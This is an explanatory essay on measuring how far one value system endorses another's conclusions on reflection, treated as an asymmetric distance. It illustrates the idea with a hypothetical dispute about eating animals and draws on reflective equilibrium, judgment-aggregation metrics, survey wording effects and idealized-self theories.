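# Mutual endorsement between value systems as an asymmetric distance

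## Value systems, reflection and the idea of distance

Mutual endorsement is a way of comparing two sets of values by whether each side, after thinking the matter through, would accept the other's conclusions. This differs from counting the opinions they share. It gives a kind of distance, which is small when acceptance is common and large when it is rare. Unlike ordinary distance, it can depend on which side it is measured from, because one side may accept far more of the other's conclusions than the other accepts in return.

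Suppose Anna believes that killing animals for food is always wrong, while Ben believes it is permissible if the animals lived well. They clearly disagree, but it is much less clear whether either would come to accept the other's conclusion after working through the other's reasons. The answer may be different for Anna than for Ben.

### Value systems and their conclusions

A value system is whatever a person, a group or an AI model uses to judge what is good, right or worth doing. The definition is deliberately loose. A utilitarian may work from the single principle that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. A village may work from custom, and most people work from a mixture of principles and customs that they could not write down. Saying that a value system "accepts" something means that someone who judged by that system would accept it.

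A conclusion is a definite evaluative claim that a value system reaches, such as "this act is wrong" or "Ben may eat this lamb". "Animals matter" is too vague to qualify, since Anna and Ben would both agree with it but mean different things. "Sheep feel pain" does not qualify either because it is a factual claim, although such facts often determine which evaluative claim a person makes.

Conclusions are easier to compare than the reasoning behind them. It is hard to compare a church's teaching with a utilitarian's principle, but anyone can say yes or no to "this act is wrong". However, agreement on conclusions can hide disagreement about reasons. The American political philosopher John Rawls welcomed this kind of agreement in his later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his hope for an "overlapping consensus", in which utilitarians, followers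 of Kant and religious believers all accept the same liberal political principles for their own reasons.

### Reflection

People sometimes agree with moral claims because they are tired or polite, or because they have not noticed what follows from them. The question is therefore what Anna and Ben would accept after reflection.

The dominant account of moral reflection among philosophers is reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments, which Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgments, the moral views a person forms when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for principles that fit and explain those judgments. Because a principle covers more than one case, it eventually conflicts with some judgment, and the person has to revise one or the other. Suppose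 Anna believes that killing animals for food is always wrong, but would not blame a stranded hiker who killed a rabbit to avoid starving. She can drop that judgment or narrow her principle. Nothing settles in advance which she should do, and even the firmest convictions are, in Rawls's phrase, only "provisional fixed points". Equilibrium is the state in which principles and judgments agree. In the narrow version of the method, a person only makes her existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pure form of the wide version is impossibly demanding, so real reflection can only approach it.

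Two people who both follow the method conscientiously may still reach different equilibria, and so may one person at different times. Critics argue that if conflicting equilibria are possible, the method justifies views only relative to whoever holds them. Measuring reflective distance between value systems depends on this possibility, because every distance would be zero if reflection led everyone to the same place. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's reply to the critics comes close to the idea of mutual endorsement. He advises a person whose equilibrium differs from someone else's to find where their reasoning diverged, whether in the starting judgments, a later revision or the choice of principles, and to ask at each such point who decided better and whether to revise now. He also points out that one can accept that somebody has reflected carefully and well without accepting that the result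 is justified.

### Why counting shared opinions misleads

Two political parties considering a coalition, or two parents deciding how to bring up a child, have reason to ask how far apart their values are, because each side will have to live with the other's judgments. The obvious method, counting the differences between their answers to a questionnaire, goes wrong in at least two ways.

Some differences between value systems matter more than others. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) review research that separates three kinds of attitude: preferences, which people regard as matters of taste; conventions, which hold within a group; and moral convictions, which people tie to fundamental right and wrong. People are very tolerant of tastes that differ from their own. Differences in convention can also cause little friction. An American, for example,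 thinks it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but perfectly acceptable in Britain. However, the more strongly people hold a view as a moral conviction, the less they tolerate others who differ on it, and the more they regard it as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues) and as valid everywhere (0.44).

People can also put the same question in different classes. Some see abortion, for example, as a matter of personal preference, while others see it as a matter of religious doctrine. Skitka and colleagues therefore measure conviction by asking each person how far a view is connected to their core moral beliefs, rather than deciding beforehand which issues are moral. Ranking a questionnaire's items by importance would raise the same difficulty, because the ranking might suit one respondent but not the other.

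Two people could differ on sixty questions out of a hundred, all about food, manners and music, and each could find the other's answers acceptable. Anna and Ben might differ on only one, but it might be the one on which neither can give way. Counting disagreements would still make Anna and Ben the closer pair. The psychological evidence supports only part of this argument, because it concerns how people feel about those who disagree with them, and Anna could tolerate Ben without accepting, on reflection, that he is right.

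The other fault is that the usual measure, the Hamming distance, can count one disagreement twice. It is the number of propositions on which two sets of judgments differ. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that the animals on a farm live well, but Ben thinks that killing them painlessly is permissible and Anna denies it. If the questionnaire also includes "these animals live well and killing them painlessly is permissible", they will differ on that too, and the distance will be two, even though the second difference follows logically from the first. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, propose counting a dispute once when the judgments two people share imply that the disputed propositions are either all true or all false. Their distance is the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of judgments into the other, which is one for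 Anna and Ben.

The correction can change the collective verdict, defined here as the one with the smallest total distance from the individual verdicts. In an example from Duddy and Piggins, seven people judge two propositions, p and q, and the compound "p and q". Two people accept all three, two accept only p, and three accept only q. By the Hamming count, the collective verdict is "only q", with a total distance of 8 against 10 for accepting everything. By the corrected measure, it is to accept everything, with a total of 5 against 6 for "only q". The two verdicts differ on p and on "p and q".

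Removing the double count still leaves every independent disagreement with equal weight, whether it concerns table manners or killing. Rast, in *Perspectival Disagreement*, makes a related complaint that every overall measure of distance between people's values tends to "average out" important information. He expects more from comparing particular aspects of value one at a time. The same complaint applies to an endorsement score, the share of the other side's conclusions that a value system accepts, because it is also an average.

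### What Anna and Ben would have to think through

Anna and Ben's dispute is a real one in moral philosophy. Ben defends rearing animals humanely and killing them painlessly for meat, a practice that McMahan (2008) calls "benign carnivorism" in *Eating animals the nice way*.

Ben's side has two main arguments. The first is that the animals would never have existed without the practice, and their lives are good, so the practice as a whole seems good for them. The second is that animals, as far as anyone can tell, have no plans or ambitions that death would prevent them from fulfilling. On this view, their suffering matters a great deal and the length of their lives matters much less.

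McMahan finds both arguments weaker than they look. Owners put their pets through painful treatment to save the animals' lives, which makes sense only if the good things in an animal's future matter. If one animal provides a meal for twenty people, each person gains a few minutes of whatever extra pleasure meat gives over a meal without it. The animal may lose several years of life, with several meals a day, and it too takes pleasure in eating. McMahan thinks the animal's interest is greater, even after a heavy discount for its weaker connection to its own future. He adds that having brought an animal into existence doesn't entitle the farmer to kill it, since parents also bring their children into existence and may not kill them.

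Ben can still reply that most farm animals cannot survive in the wild, and that a slow death from hunger or disease is worse than a painless one. If nobody has a duty to feed the animals until they die of old age, killing them may be permissible after all, and Ben may ask why eating the meat would then be wrong.

Anna's view also needs more support than McMahan's argument gives it. He weighs interests and concludes that the killing is unjustified *in general*, but Anna said *always*. Her claim would be stronger if animals had the kind of right not to be killed that people have, but McMahan doubts that they do. He thinks it permissible to kill one chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, though nobody may kill one child to save two others. He also supposes, without citing a survey, that most people who gave up meat on moral grounds would accept killing an animal when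 a person's life depended on it. The hiker and the rabbit is such a case, and it involves killing for food.

The exact wording of a conclusion therefore matters. Even if the argument about interests fully convinced Ben, he could accept "killing this lamb for tonight's dinner is wrong" and still reject "killing animals for food is always wrong". He would have moved most of the way towards Anna in practice without accepting her claim.

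### The rules of distance

In mathematics a distance, or metric, is a rule that assigns a number, zero or greater, to every pair of things. Write d(A,B) for the distance from A to B. The rule has to meet three conditions, or axioms:

- Coincidence: d(A,B) = 0 if A and B are the same thing, and only then.
- Symmetry: d(A,B) = d(B,A). The way there is as long as the way back.
- The triangle inequality: d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C). Going by way of a third point never makes the journey shorter than going direct.

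Road distance, measured along the shortest route on two-way roads, meets all three. If a village is 8 kilometres from a mill and the mill is 5 kilometres from a church, the church is at most 13 kilometres from the village, because one can drive there via the mill.

Travel time in a city of one-way streets is not symmetric. The drive from the station to the hospital may take four minutes and the drive back nine, because the return trip has to use another street. The other two axioms still hold: staying put takes no time, and the fastest drive from the station to the school takes no longer than driving to the hospital first and then on to the school. Mathematicians often call such a measure a quasimetric.

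The usual measures of distance between people's values are symmetric, so Anna is as far from Ben as Ben is from Anna. One of them, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of options that two people rank in opposite orders. Rast shows that symmetry fails once the measure gives more weight to differences near the top of a person's own ranking, and he concludes that the result is no longer a proper distance.

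Endorsement can break all three axioms. A person may, on reflection, reject a conclusion she reached last year, which puts her at some distance from herself. Two people with different value systems may accept all of each other's conclusions, so the distance between their value systems is zero. Anna may accept Ben's conclusions while Ben rejects hers. Anna may also accept nearly all of Ben's conclusions, and Ben nearly all of Carol's, while Anna accepts almost none of Carol's.

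"Distance" is therefore a loose term for endorsement, but it has been used this way before. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) calls the distance between a person and their own extrapolated wishes short if the person would readily agree once someone explained. On a map, the distances from A to B and from B to C limit how far A can be from C. Endorsement has no such limit, so even if we know how Anna judges Ben and how Ben judges a third person, someone still has to ask Anna how she judges the third person.

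## From a yes-or-no verdict to a directed score

Call the person whose conclusions come up for judgment the author, and the person who judges them the endorser. Measuring how far the endorser accepts the author's conclusions takes five steps:

1. List the author's conclusions, or draw a sample of them.
2. Put each one to the endorser, together with the author's reasons for it.
3. Give the endorser time to reflect.
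4. Record the verdict, yes or no.
5. Divide the number of yeses by the number of conclusions.

The reasons matter because Ben may reject the bare claim "killing this lamb is wrong" but accept it once he has weighed the lamb's remaining years against his own pleasure at dinner. Endorsement is acceptance that results from reflecting on the reasons. A yes given without that reflection is only acceptance, which can have any cause.

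The endorsement score for endorser A and author B is

E(A→B) = |Con(B) ∩ Acc(A)| / |Con(B)|

Con(B) is the set of conclusions that B reaches, and Acc(A) is the set that A accepts on reflection. The sign ∩ picks out what the two sets share, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The endorsement distance is the share that A does not endorse:

d(A,B) = 1 − E(A→B)

If Anna has ten conclusions about food and animals and Ben endorses seven of them, E(Ben→Anna) is 0.7 and d(Ben,Anna) is 0.3.

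Acc(A) can be much wider than Con(A), because people can accept conclusions they would never have reached. Ben may never have wondered whether people ought to give thanks before a meal, but he may well accept Anna's conclusion once he hears her reasons.

Computer scientists use a ratio of the same form, called containment, to find near-duplicate documents. *Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* (2025) defines it as the number of items two sets share, divided by the size of one of them. Suppose Anna has 10 conclusions, Ben has 40, and 8 appear on both lists. Ben's list contains 0.8 of Anna's, and hers contains 0.2 of his. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number of different items on the two lists combined, is 8/42, or 0.19, in both directions.

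With containment, the scores in the two directions differ only if the lists differ in length. Endorsement scores can differ between lists of equal length, because they measure how much of one person's list the other accepts. For example, if Anna and Ben each have ten conclusions and none in common, Ben could still endorse seven of hers while she endorses four of his.

### What counts as a yes

Anna believes that "a life without meat is a decent way to live" and that "killing animals for food is always wrong". Ben accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The first describes a life she can lead without troubling him, while the second condemns what he does. Ben's distance from Anna would be 0 if a researcher asked him only about the first claim, and 1 if the researcher asked only about the second.

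"Accept" also comes in grades. The table lists five and shows, with invented numbers, how many of Anna's ten conclusions have each one as the highest grade Ben gives them. He finds the tenth conclusion intolerable.

| Grade | What Ben means by it | Conclusions with this as their highest grade | E(Ben→Anna) if this grade is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | Mistaken, but people should be free to live by it | 2 | 0.9 |
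| Permissible | There is nothing wrong with living by it | 3 | 0.7 |
| As good as mine | I have no reason to prefer my own answer | 2 | 0.4 |
| Better than mine | Hers is the better answer | 1 | 0.2 |
| I would adopt it | I will live by it from now on | 1 | 0.1 |

Ben's opinions are the same in every row, but his distance from Anna ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which grade it is measured from.

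The lowest grade, "tolerable", is a doubtful kind of acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration, people can tolerate only what they object to; otherwise they are indifferent or approve. Their reasons for putting up with it must also outweigh the objection, so that they find it "wrong, but not intolerably wrong". A score that counts conclusions graded "tolerable" or higher shows whether two people could live side by side, but it includes conclusions that the endorser thinks are false. The examples below count only those graded "permissible" or higher.

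Many psychologists have asked people whether an act is "appropriate", but this question is ambiguous, according to *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*. An act may be forbidden, permissible but optional, or required. Two people who both regard an act as optional could answer differently if one takes "appropriate" to mean permissible and the other takes it to mean required.

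One of the top two grades can also apply without the other. Ben may grant that Anna's rule about buying eggs is better than his and still not adopt it, because his family shops together and would have to change as well. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes experiments in which "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" drew different patterns of answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who give an act a high grade would also give it the lower ones. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) had 660 people judge dilemmas in which someone could commit a small wrong to prevent a larger harm. People judged the act more harshly when asked whether the agent should do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. That fits an ordered scale, since one can allow an act without recommending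 it, although Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suspect that people were trying not to look callous. They also cite an earlier experiment on diverting a runaway trolley, in which more people said that the trolley should be diverted than said that diverting it was permissible, so some people evidently give the higher grade without the lower one. "Permissible" may have sounded like a legal term to them, since in the 2017 study, telling people whether the act was legal affected judgments of impermissibility nearly twice as strongly as any others.

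Smaller changes of wording have much less effect. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people fifteen stories and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, that the behaviour was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The averages were 5.81, 5.80, 5.59 and 5.45, respectively. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that studies using different words are still comparable. A yes-or-no measure is a little more sensitive to wording than these averages suggest, because a small shift can flip the verdict of someone near the middle of the scale.

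Summarising all the verdicts could avoid the need to choose a grade. The median of Ben's ten verdicts is "permissible", and finding it requires only the order of the grades. A mean also requires a number for each grade, so someone must decide how much higher "I would adopt it" scores than "better than mine". *Comparing Methods for Distance-based Many-valued Judgment Aggregation* (Thölke and Fermüller, 2026) compares median and average methods for combining several judges' verdicts when more than two answers are possible. For endorsement the median seems safer, since Rast warns that one person's "much better" may not be comparable with another's.

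### Which conclusions, and how much each one counts

A utilitarian has a conclusion about almost every act, so nobody can ask an endorser about every conclusion in Con(B). A random sample can be used to estimate the share endorsed, with a known margin of error. If Ben endorses 70 of 100 conclusions drawn at random from Anna's, the true share probably lies between 0.61 and 0.79. If Anna endorses 60 of 100 drawn from his, the gap between the two scores is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.07. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is not good evidence that the endorsement is lopsided.

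These figures hold only if the verdicts are independent. If Anna's list includes "killing this lamb is wrong" and "killing that lamb is wrong", Ben will almost certainly give both the same answer, so a hundred such items provide far less information than a hundred independent ones. Duddy and Piggins's correction for double counting can't be applied directly, because it compares two complete sets of judgments and gives the same distance in both directions. A simpler remedy is to group conclusions whose verdicts depend on each other and draw one from each group.

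A researcher can also start from a fixed pool of statements and treat each author's verdicts on them as that author's conclusions. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the values of language models, contains such a pool and labels each statement according to several theories of value. For example, one statement claims that seeking high status for one's achievements is morally valuable. The paper labels it as power in one theory, as authority and loyalty in another, and as hierarchy, group loyalty and competition in a third. The labels help a researcher avoid a sample that is all about one topic, such as fairness.

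The sample can still be too easy to endorse. One statement in the pool is "Honouring ancestors and past generations can be an important moral practice". Hardly anyone would reject it, because "can be" commits its author to so little. An author whose list consisted of such statements would score close to 1 with everybody, so the sample should include conclusions that rule something out.

A researcher can give each conclusion c a weight w(c), so that a conclusion about table manners counts less than one about killing. The score is then the total weight of the endorsed conclusions divided by the total weight of all the conclusions. Suppose Anna gives "killing animals for food is always wrong" a weight of 10 and her other nine conclusions a weight of 1 each. If Ben endorses seven of those nine but not the one about killing animals, weighting lowers his score from 0.7 to 7/19, or about 0.37.

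The score must specify whose weights it uses. With Anna's weights, it measures how much Ben accepts of what matters to her, while with Ben's it measures how much he minds the parts he rejects. A researcher also can't infer the weights from a ranking. Rast imagines politicians ranking sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a military threat and air strikes as responses to a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons. Someone who puts the threat and the strikes last may still care most about the order of those two, because lives depend on it.

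Some endorsers will decline to answer. Slavkovik and Jamroga write in *Distance-Based Judgment Aggregation of Three-Valued Judgments with Weights* that earlier rules for combining people's judgments required a verdict on every issue and ignored weights. They devised rules that allow for both abstentions and weights. An endorsement score can count an abstention as a no, count it as half a yes, or leave it out. If Ben says yes to six conclusions, says no to two and abstains on two, his score is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.75, respectively.

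The choice can matter far more than that in practice. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports surveys from spring 2025 that let people call a practice morally wrong, morally acceptable or "not a moral issue". Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll question that offered only "acceptable" and "wrong". The table shows the share of American adults who accept each practice. The "left out" row is calculated from Pew's figures.

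| Treatment of "not a moral issue" | Abortion | Gambling | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not accepting | 21% | 20% | 41% |
| Left out | 31% | 41% | 91% |
| Counted as accepting | 52% | 70% | 96% |
| Not offered (Gallup) | 49% | 57% | not asked |

These figures are shares of people judging one practice, and an endorsement score is one endorser's share of yeses, but both have the same counting problem. The year between the surveys does not explain the gap on gambling, because Gallup's figure fell by at least six points over that year and so was even further from Pew's 20% at the start.

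"Not a moral issue" is also closer to a position than an abstention. Pew Research Center found that 54% of adults gave that answer about eating meat. Anna says that killing animals for food is always wrong, and most of those people would presumably disagree. Ben says that it is permissible, and many of them would probably agree, though some might object to treating it as a moral question at all. The same answer can therefore imply rejecting Anna's claim and endorsing Ben's. "I don't know" is a different answer, and a researcher who wants to handle the two separately has to offer both.

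### The endorsement matrix

With more than two value systems, the scores form a table called the endorsement matrix. Each row belongs to an endorser and each column to an author. Here is one for Anna, Ben and Carol, with ten conclusions each and invented scores:

| Endorser | Anna's conclusions | Ben's conclusions | Carol's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Ben** | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
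| **Carol** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ben's row shows that he endorses 0.7 of Anna's conclusions, while her row shows that she endorses 0.4 of his. Filling in the table takes 90 verdicts because three endorsers each judge thirty conclusions. Ten value systems with fifty conclusions each would take 5,000 verdicts.

In a table of road distances, every diagonal entry is zero because a town is no distance from itself. The diagonal entries of an endorsement matrix can fall below 1, the score that corresponds to zero distance, because people sometimes reject their own conclusions on reflection. Anna scores 0.9 with herself because she gave up "killing animals for food is always wrong" after thinking about the starving hiker and the rabbit.

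The diagonal also affects how to read the rest of the table. Ben rejects three of Anna's conclusions, but she no longer holds one of those three herself. Of the nine she still holds, he endorses seven, or 0.78. Carol endorses only 0.8 of Ben's conclusions, but that is also the share she endorses of her own. The diagonal is useless at the grade "better than mine", because no conclusion can be better than itself.

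Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, study a formal analogue of the diagonal. In their model, people with good or bad reputations meet in pairs, and observers update the reputations after every meeting. A moral system consists of a strategy, which prescribes when to cooperate, and a norm, which determines whom observers call good. Peña and colleagues call a system consistent if its norm approves of exactly those who follow its strategy, provided that their partners follow it too. Of the "leading eight", the best-known systems that sustain cooperation, only two are consistent.

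A norm can fail this test by condemning an action that the strategy prescribes. Peña and colleagues define a broader class of "righteous" systems, whose norms may condemn a prescribed action in one of the four combinations of the two players' reputations. If the combinations are weighted equally, a system with one such conflict has a diagonal entry of 0.75.

A norm can also fail by being too permissive. In one of the leading eight, a person in good standing is supposed to refuse cooperation to a partner in bad standing, but observers think no worse of someone who cooperates anyway. The norm permits everything the strategy prescribes, so the diagonal entry is 1, but Acc is wider than Con. In the model, this leniency means that people who cooperate with everyone can spread through the population and displace the original strategy in games where each player does best by matching the other's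 action.

Peña and colleagues found that the most stable cooperative systems were all consistent. But their result is about which systems survive competition, and it gives Anna no reason to keep a conclusion the hiker has talked her out of.

### One number from two directions

Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, so it is the same in both directions. Suppose Anna ranks four foods, from most to least acceptable, as beans, eggs, fish, beef, and Ben ranks them as eggs, fish, beans, beef. They disagree about two of the six pairs, because Anna puts beans above eggs and fish, while Ben puts beans below both. The distance is 2, or 2/6 = 0.33 as a share of all pairs, whether we start from Anna's list or Ben's.

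Kendall's tau is easy to compute, obeys all three axioms of distance and doesn't require anyone to reflect. It measures how alike two rankings are, but not whether Anna would find Ben's preference for eggs over beans harmless or appalling. Giving more weight to the top of each person's ranking captures some of that person's perspective, but makes the distance asymmetric.

Some purposes, such as sorting many value systems into groups, need a single number for each pair. The obvious candidates are the maximum, the mean and the minimum of the two distances. Ben is 0.3 from Anna and she is 0.6 from him, so the maximum is 0.6, the mean is 0.45 and the minimum is 0.3.

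The maximum suits a coalition because it is low only when both sides are accepting. It corresponds to mutual endorsement, which requires both scores to be above a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the larger distance must be below 0.5, so Anna and Ben fail with 0.6. The maximum leaves out the more accepting side's score, so it would still be 0.6 if Ben endorsed all of Anna's conclusions.

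Averaging the two distances loses the difference between them. Anna and Ben's mean distance would also be 0.45 if he endorsed everything she concluded and she endorsed only a tenth of what he concluded.

The minimum ignores the less accepting side's score. Its counterpart for plain sets is the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared items by the size of the smaller set. *Interpolating between the Jaccard distance and an analogue of the normalized information distance* (2021) notes that this coefficient equals 1 whenever one set contains the other. A three-article creed would therefore perfectly match a thousand-page code that included those articles. Likewise, the minimum endorsement distance is 0 if Ben accepts all of Anna's conclusions, even if she accepts none of his. The minimum is still useful for deciding whether at least one of them could live under the other's conclusions.

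Taking the maximum, mean or minimum of the two distances makes the measure symmetric, but none of these guarantees the triangle inequality, so the result is still not a proper distance. Rast thinks that making his own one-sided measures symmetric would "miss the point", since they are meant to show the difference between the two views. The same is true of endorsement, so the safest practice is to publish both distances. Readers given 0.3 and 0.6 can calculate any of the three summaries themselves, which they couldn't do from the mean of 0.45 alone.

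## What makes acceptance count as reflective

An endorsement score depends on which version of Ben judges Anna's conclusions, and there are at least three. Ben as he is today might accept four of her ten conclusions. After hearing her reasons and thinking them over, he might accept seven. A third version, with full information and unlimited time to think, is hypothetical, and nobody knows how many he would accept.

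Ben as he is today is the easiest version of Ben to ask, but some of his answers may rest on mistakes. He may reject "buying this lamb is wrong" only because he falsely believes that the farmer treats the animals well. A conversation with Anna could correct that, but Ben would then have heard only one advocate on one evening, and a rival with an equally good case might have led him to a different view. Both problems are reasons to give Ben more facts and more time, and the obvious limit is a Ben who has all the facts and unlimited time.

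### The self with full information

Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea of consulting a fully informed self back to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would not want to drink it if he knew what it was. But a fully informed self has different needs from the actual one. A person who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, while her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual one to do. The distance measure has to ask for advice in the same way. An informed Ben already knows everything about the farm, so he has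 to judge "Ben should visit the farm before he buys there" as advice to the uninformed Ben.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the general view in his essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), under the name "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because that person would have certain favourable attitudes to it after some process of idealization. On this view, the idealized self's attitudes make the thing valuable for the person, rather than revealing a value it already had. An endorsement score doesn't depend on that claim, since it records what Ben would accept, not whether he would be right. It does depend on there being a definite process, and most of Carlsmith's essay is about how hard it is to specify one.

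It would be easy to check that idealization preserved a person's values if people were built like Clippy, an imaginary robot with the goal "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. An engineer could make Clippy as knowledgeable as she liked and check that the slot still held the same words. People instead have a tangle of habits, desires and principles, which idealization is supposed to make coherent. We can't require the process to preserve a person's real values, because on this view those values are whatever the process produces.

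Carlsmith also doubts that the idealized self would be recognisable. A being with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls his own version "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows present-day Joe its favourite world, in which light bounces in intricate patterns between microscopic mirrored machines. The machines compute something for which Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe can say only that it is a bit like happiness, and it probably isn't conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself, but galaxy Joe assures him that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith can find no fact that settles whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that Joe can't see or has become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

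Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call this brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. If full information includes having read every book, she ends up an egoist and would reject many conclusions she accepts today.

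The order of Ben's experiences may also matter. If he befriends a Stoic who has libertarian friends when he is twenty, he may interpret everything else in light of that friendship. If he met her at forty instead, he might read the same books and draw other lessons. Two versions of Ben could learn exactly the same facts and end up with different values. The facts also wouldn't settle his internal conflicts. Carlsmith argues that if partial knowledge of the world can't tell Ben what to want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either.

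### The score at the two extremes

Let R stand for a reflection procedure: what the endorser may read, hear and undergo, in what order and for how long. Acc_R(A) is the set of conclusions that A accepts after going through R, and the score becomes

E_R(A→B) = |Con(B) ∩ Acc_R(A)| / |Con(B)|

If R may change nothing, Acc_R(A) is what A accepts already. The score is then an opinion poll, mistakes included.

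At the other extreme, R may be any procedure, and a conclusion counts as endorsed if at least one procedure would bring A to accept it. Carlsmith points out that enough tampering with a brain could produce someone who wants to maximize suffering or eat bricks. A suitable procedure would then exist for every conclusion, so every score would be 1 and every distance would be 0. Ben would be at distance 0 from both Anna and a butcher who thinks killing animals for food is never wrong. Requiring A to accept the conclusion after every procedure doesn't help, because some procedure would turn A against any given conclusion, and every distance would be 1.

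The measure must therefore distinguish persuasion, which changes Ben's mind by giving him something relevant to the question, from manipulation, which changes it in some other way. Where there is an independent truth, we can often detect manipulation by checking the result against it. If an orator convinces Ben that two and two make five, we know he has led Ben astray. An idealizing subjectivist has no independent truth about values to check against. A researcher who believes in objective moral truths is hardly better off, because using them to decide which of Ben's changes of mind are legitimate would make Ben's score a measure of how far Anna is right.

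A person's approval of the process that changed their values is not enough to show that the process was a good one. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap", because almost any process, with almost any outcome, can produce it. If someone brainwashes Joe into caring only about paperclips, the new Joe will probably approve of the brainwashing because it led him to pursue paperclips. Similarly, if hypnosis made Ben accept all ten of Anna's conclusions, his gratitude to the hypnotist would be another effect of the hypnosis.

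### Limits on what may change a mind

A more promising limit is that persuasion must depend on content. If a speaker could have talked Ben into the opposite conclusion just as easily, what Ben heard about lambs is not what persuaded him. A researcher can test for this by having the same speaker argue the opposite view equally well to other people who start out much like Ben. If most of them accept whichever case they hear, their acceptance is weak evidence about the conclusion. The same test would detect a judge that agrees with whatever it is shown.

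As a definition of legitimate persuasion, though, the rule is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. People love the town they grew up in, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Their attachment depends little on what the town is like, yet few would call it a product of manipulation. The egoist novel, by contrast, passes the test because its effect depends on its message. Carlsmith worries that some ideas might take over a mind through their content.

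Ben's approval could supply the missing restriction. Before he starts, he might agree to read, argue with Anna and sleep on it, but rule out hypnosis and drugs. Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating human wishes includes a similar condition, that they be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Approval in advance, unlike self-ratification, keeps the result connected to the person whose values are in question.

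But Ben may have no settled view about how to reflect. He may trust his feelings on some days and distrust them on others, and telling him to resolve the conflict by the best method doesn't help, because he doesn't know which method is best. It is also unclear why his opinions about method should take priority over his other attitudes. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most accounts of her ideal self remove the cruel desire and keep the wish, although both are desires and the cruel one may be stronger.

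Approval in advance can also be a mistake. Someone might choose a method that fixes his present beliefs and shuts out later evidence, or agree to stare at a hypnotic pattern. Ben could object that such a person wouldn't choose that method if he were better informed, but this again appeals to an idealized self, and someone has to say how to idealize him. Even a sensible choice remains open to revision. If Ben's preferred way of balancing principles against judgments required him to give up his loyalty to his family, he might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

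A veto at each step deals with part of this, since Ben no longer has to approve the whole procedure blind. He can stop when an argument starts to feel like pressure, or go back when he sees where it leads. But it is hard to decide whether the veto should belong to Ben as he was at the start or as he is at each stage. If it belongs to Ben as he was at the start, he may block a step because he doesn't yet understand it, and he can refuse to learn how the lambs die, so the veto protects his ignorance along with his values. If it belongs to Ben as he is at each stage, earlier steps have already shaped how he judges the next one, and a long run of approved steps can leave him with values he would have rejected at the start.

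Adding supervisors doesn't remove the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step of reasoning until ten more copies have thought about that step for another thousand. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies, a thousand years, or one layer of checking. Wherever he stops, some step is left unchecked and might be a mistake. This is a serious objection to a theory on which the final verdict makes things valuable, but it is less serious for a measurement, because a researcher can stop after a month and report that she did, just as she has to report which grade of acceptance she counted.

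### Outlooks that have to be lived

Even if a researcher could settle all these questions of procedure, one mind might be unable to hold everything it had to judge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. He worried about uniting every life one could lead in "a single consciousness", a phrase Bramble quotes in a review of Sobel's later book *From Valuing to Value*. Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one can make a person unfit to judge another. In his example, someone who has already experienced many kisses cannot find out what any of the later ones would have been like as a first kiss.

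Sobel considered a way around this, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 call the amnesia model. The idealized person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it from the old one. A monk's contentment might look like numbness to someone who also remembers thirty years as a war reporter. Sobel thought the process might drive the person insane. He also thought someone who had known such perfection might judge her ordinary self better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after a severe brain injury.

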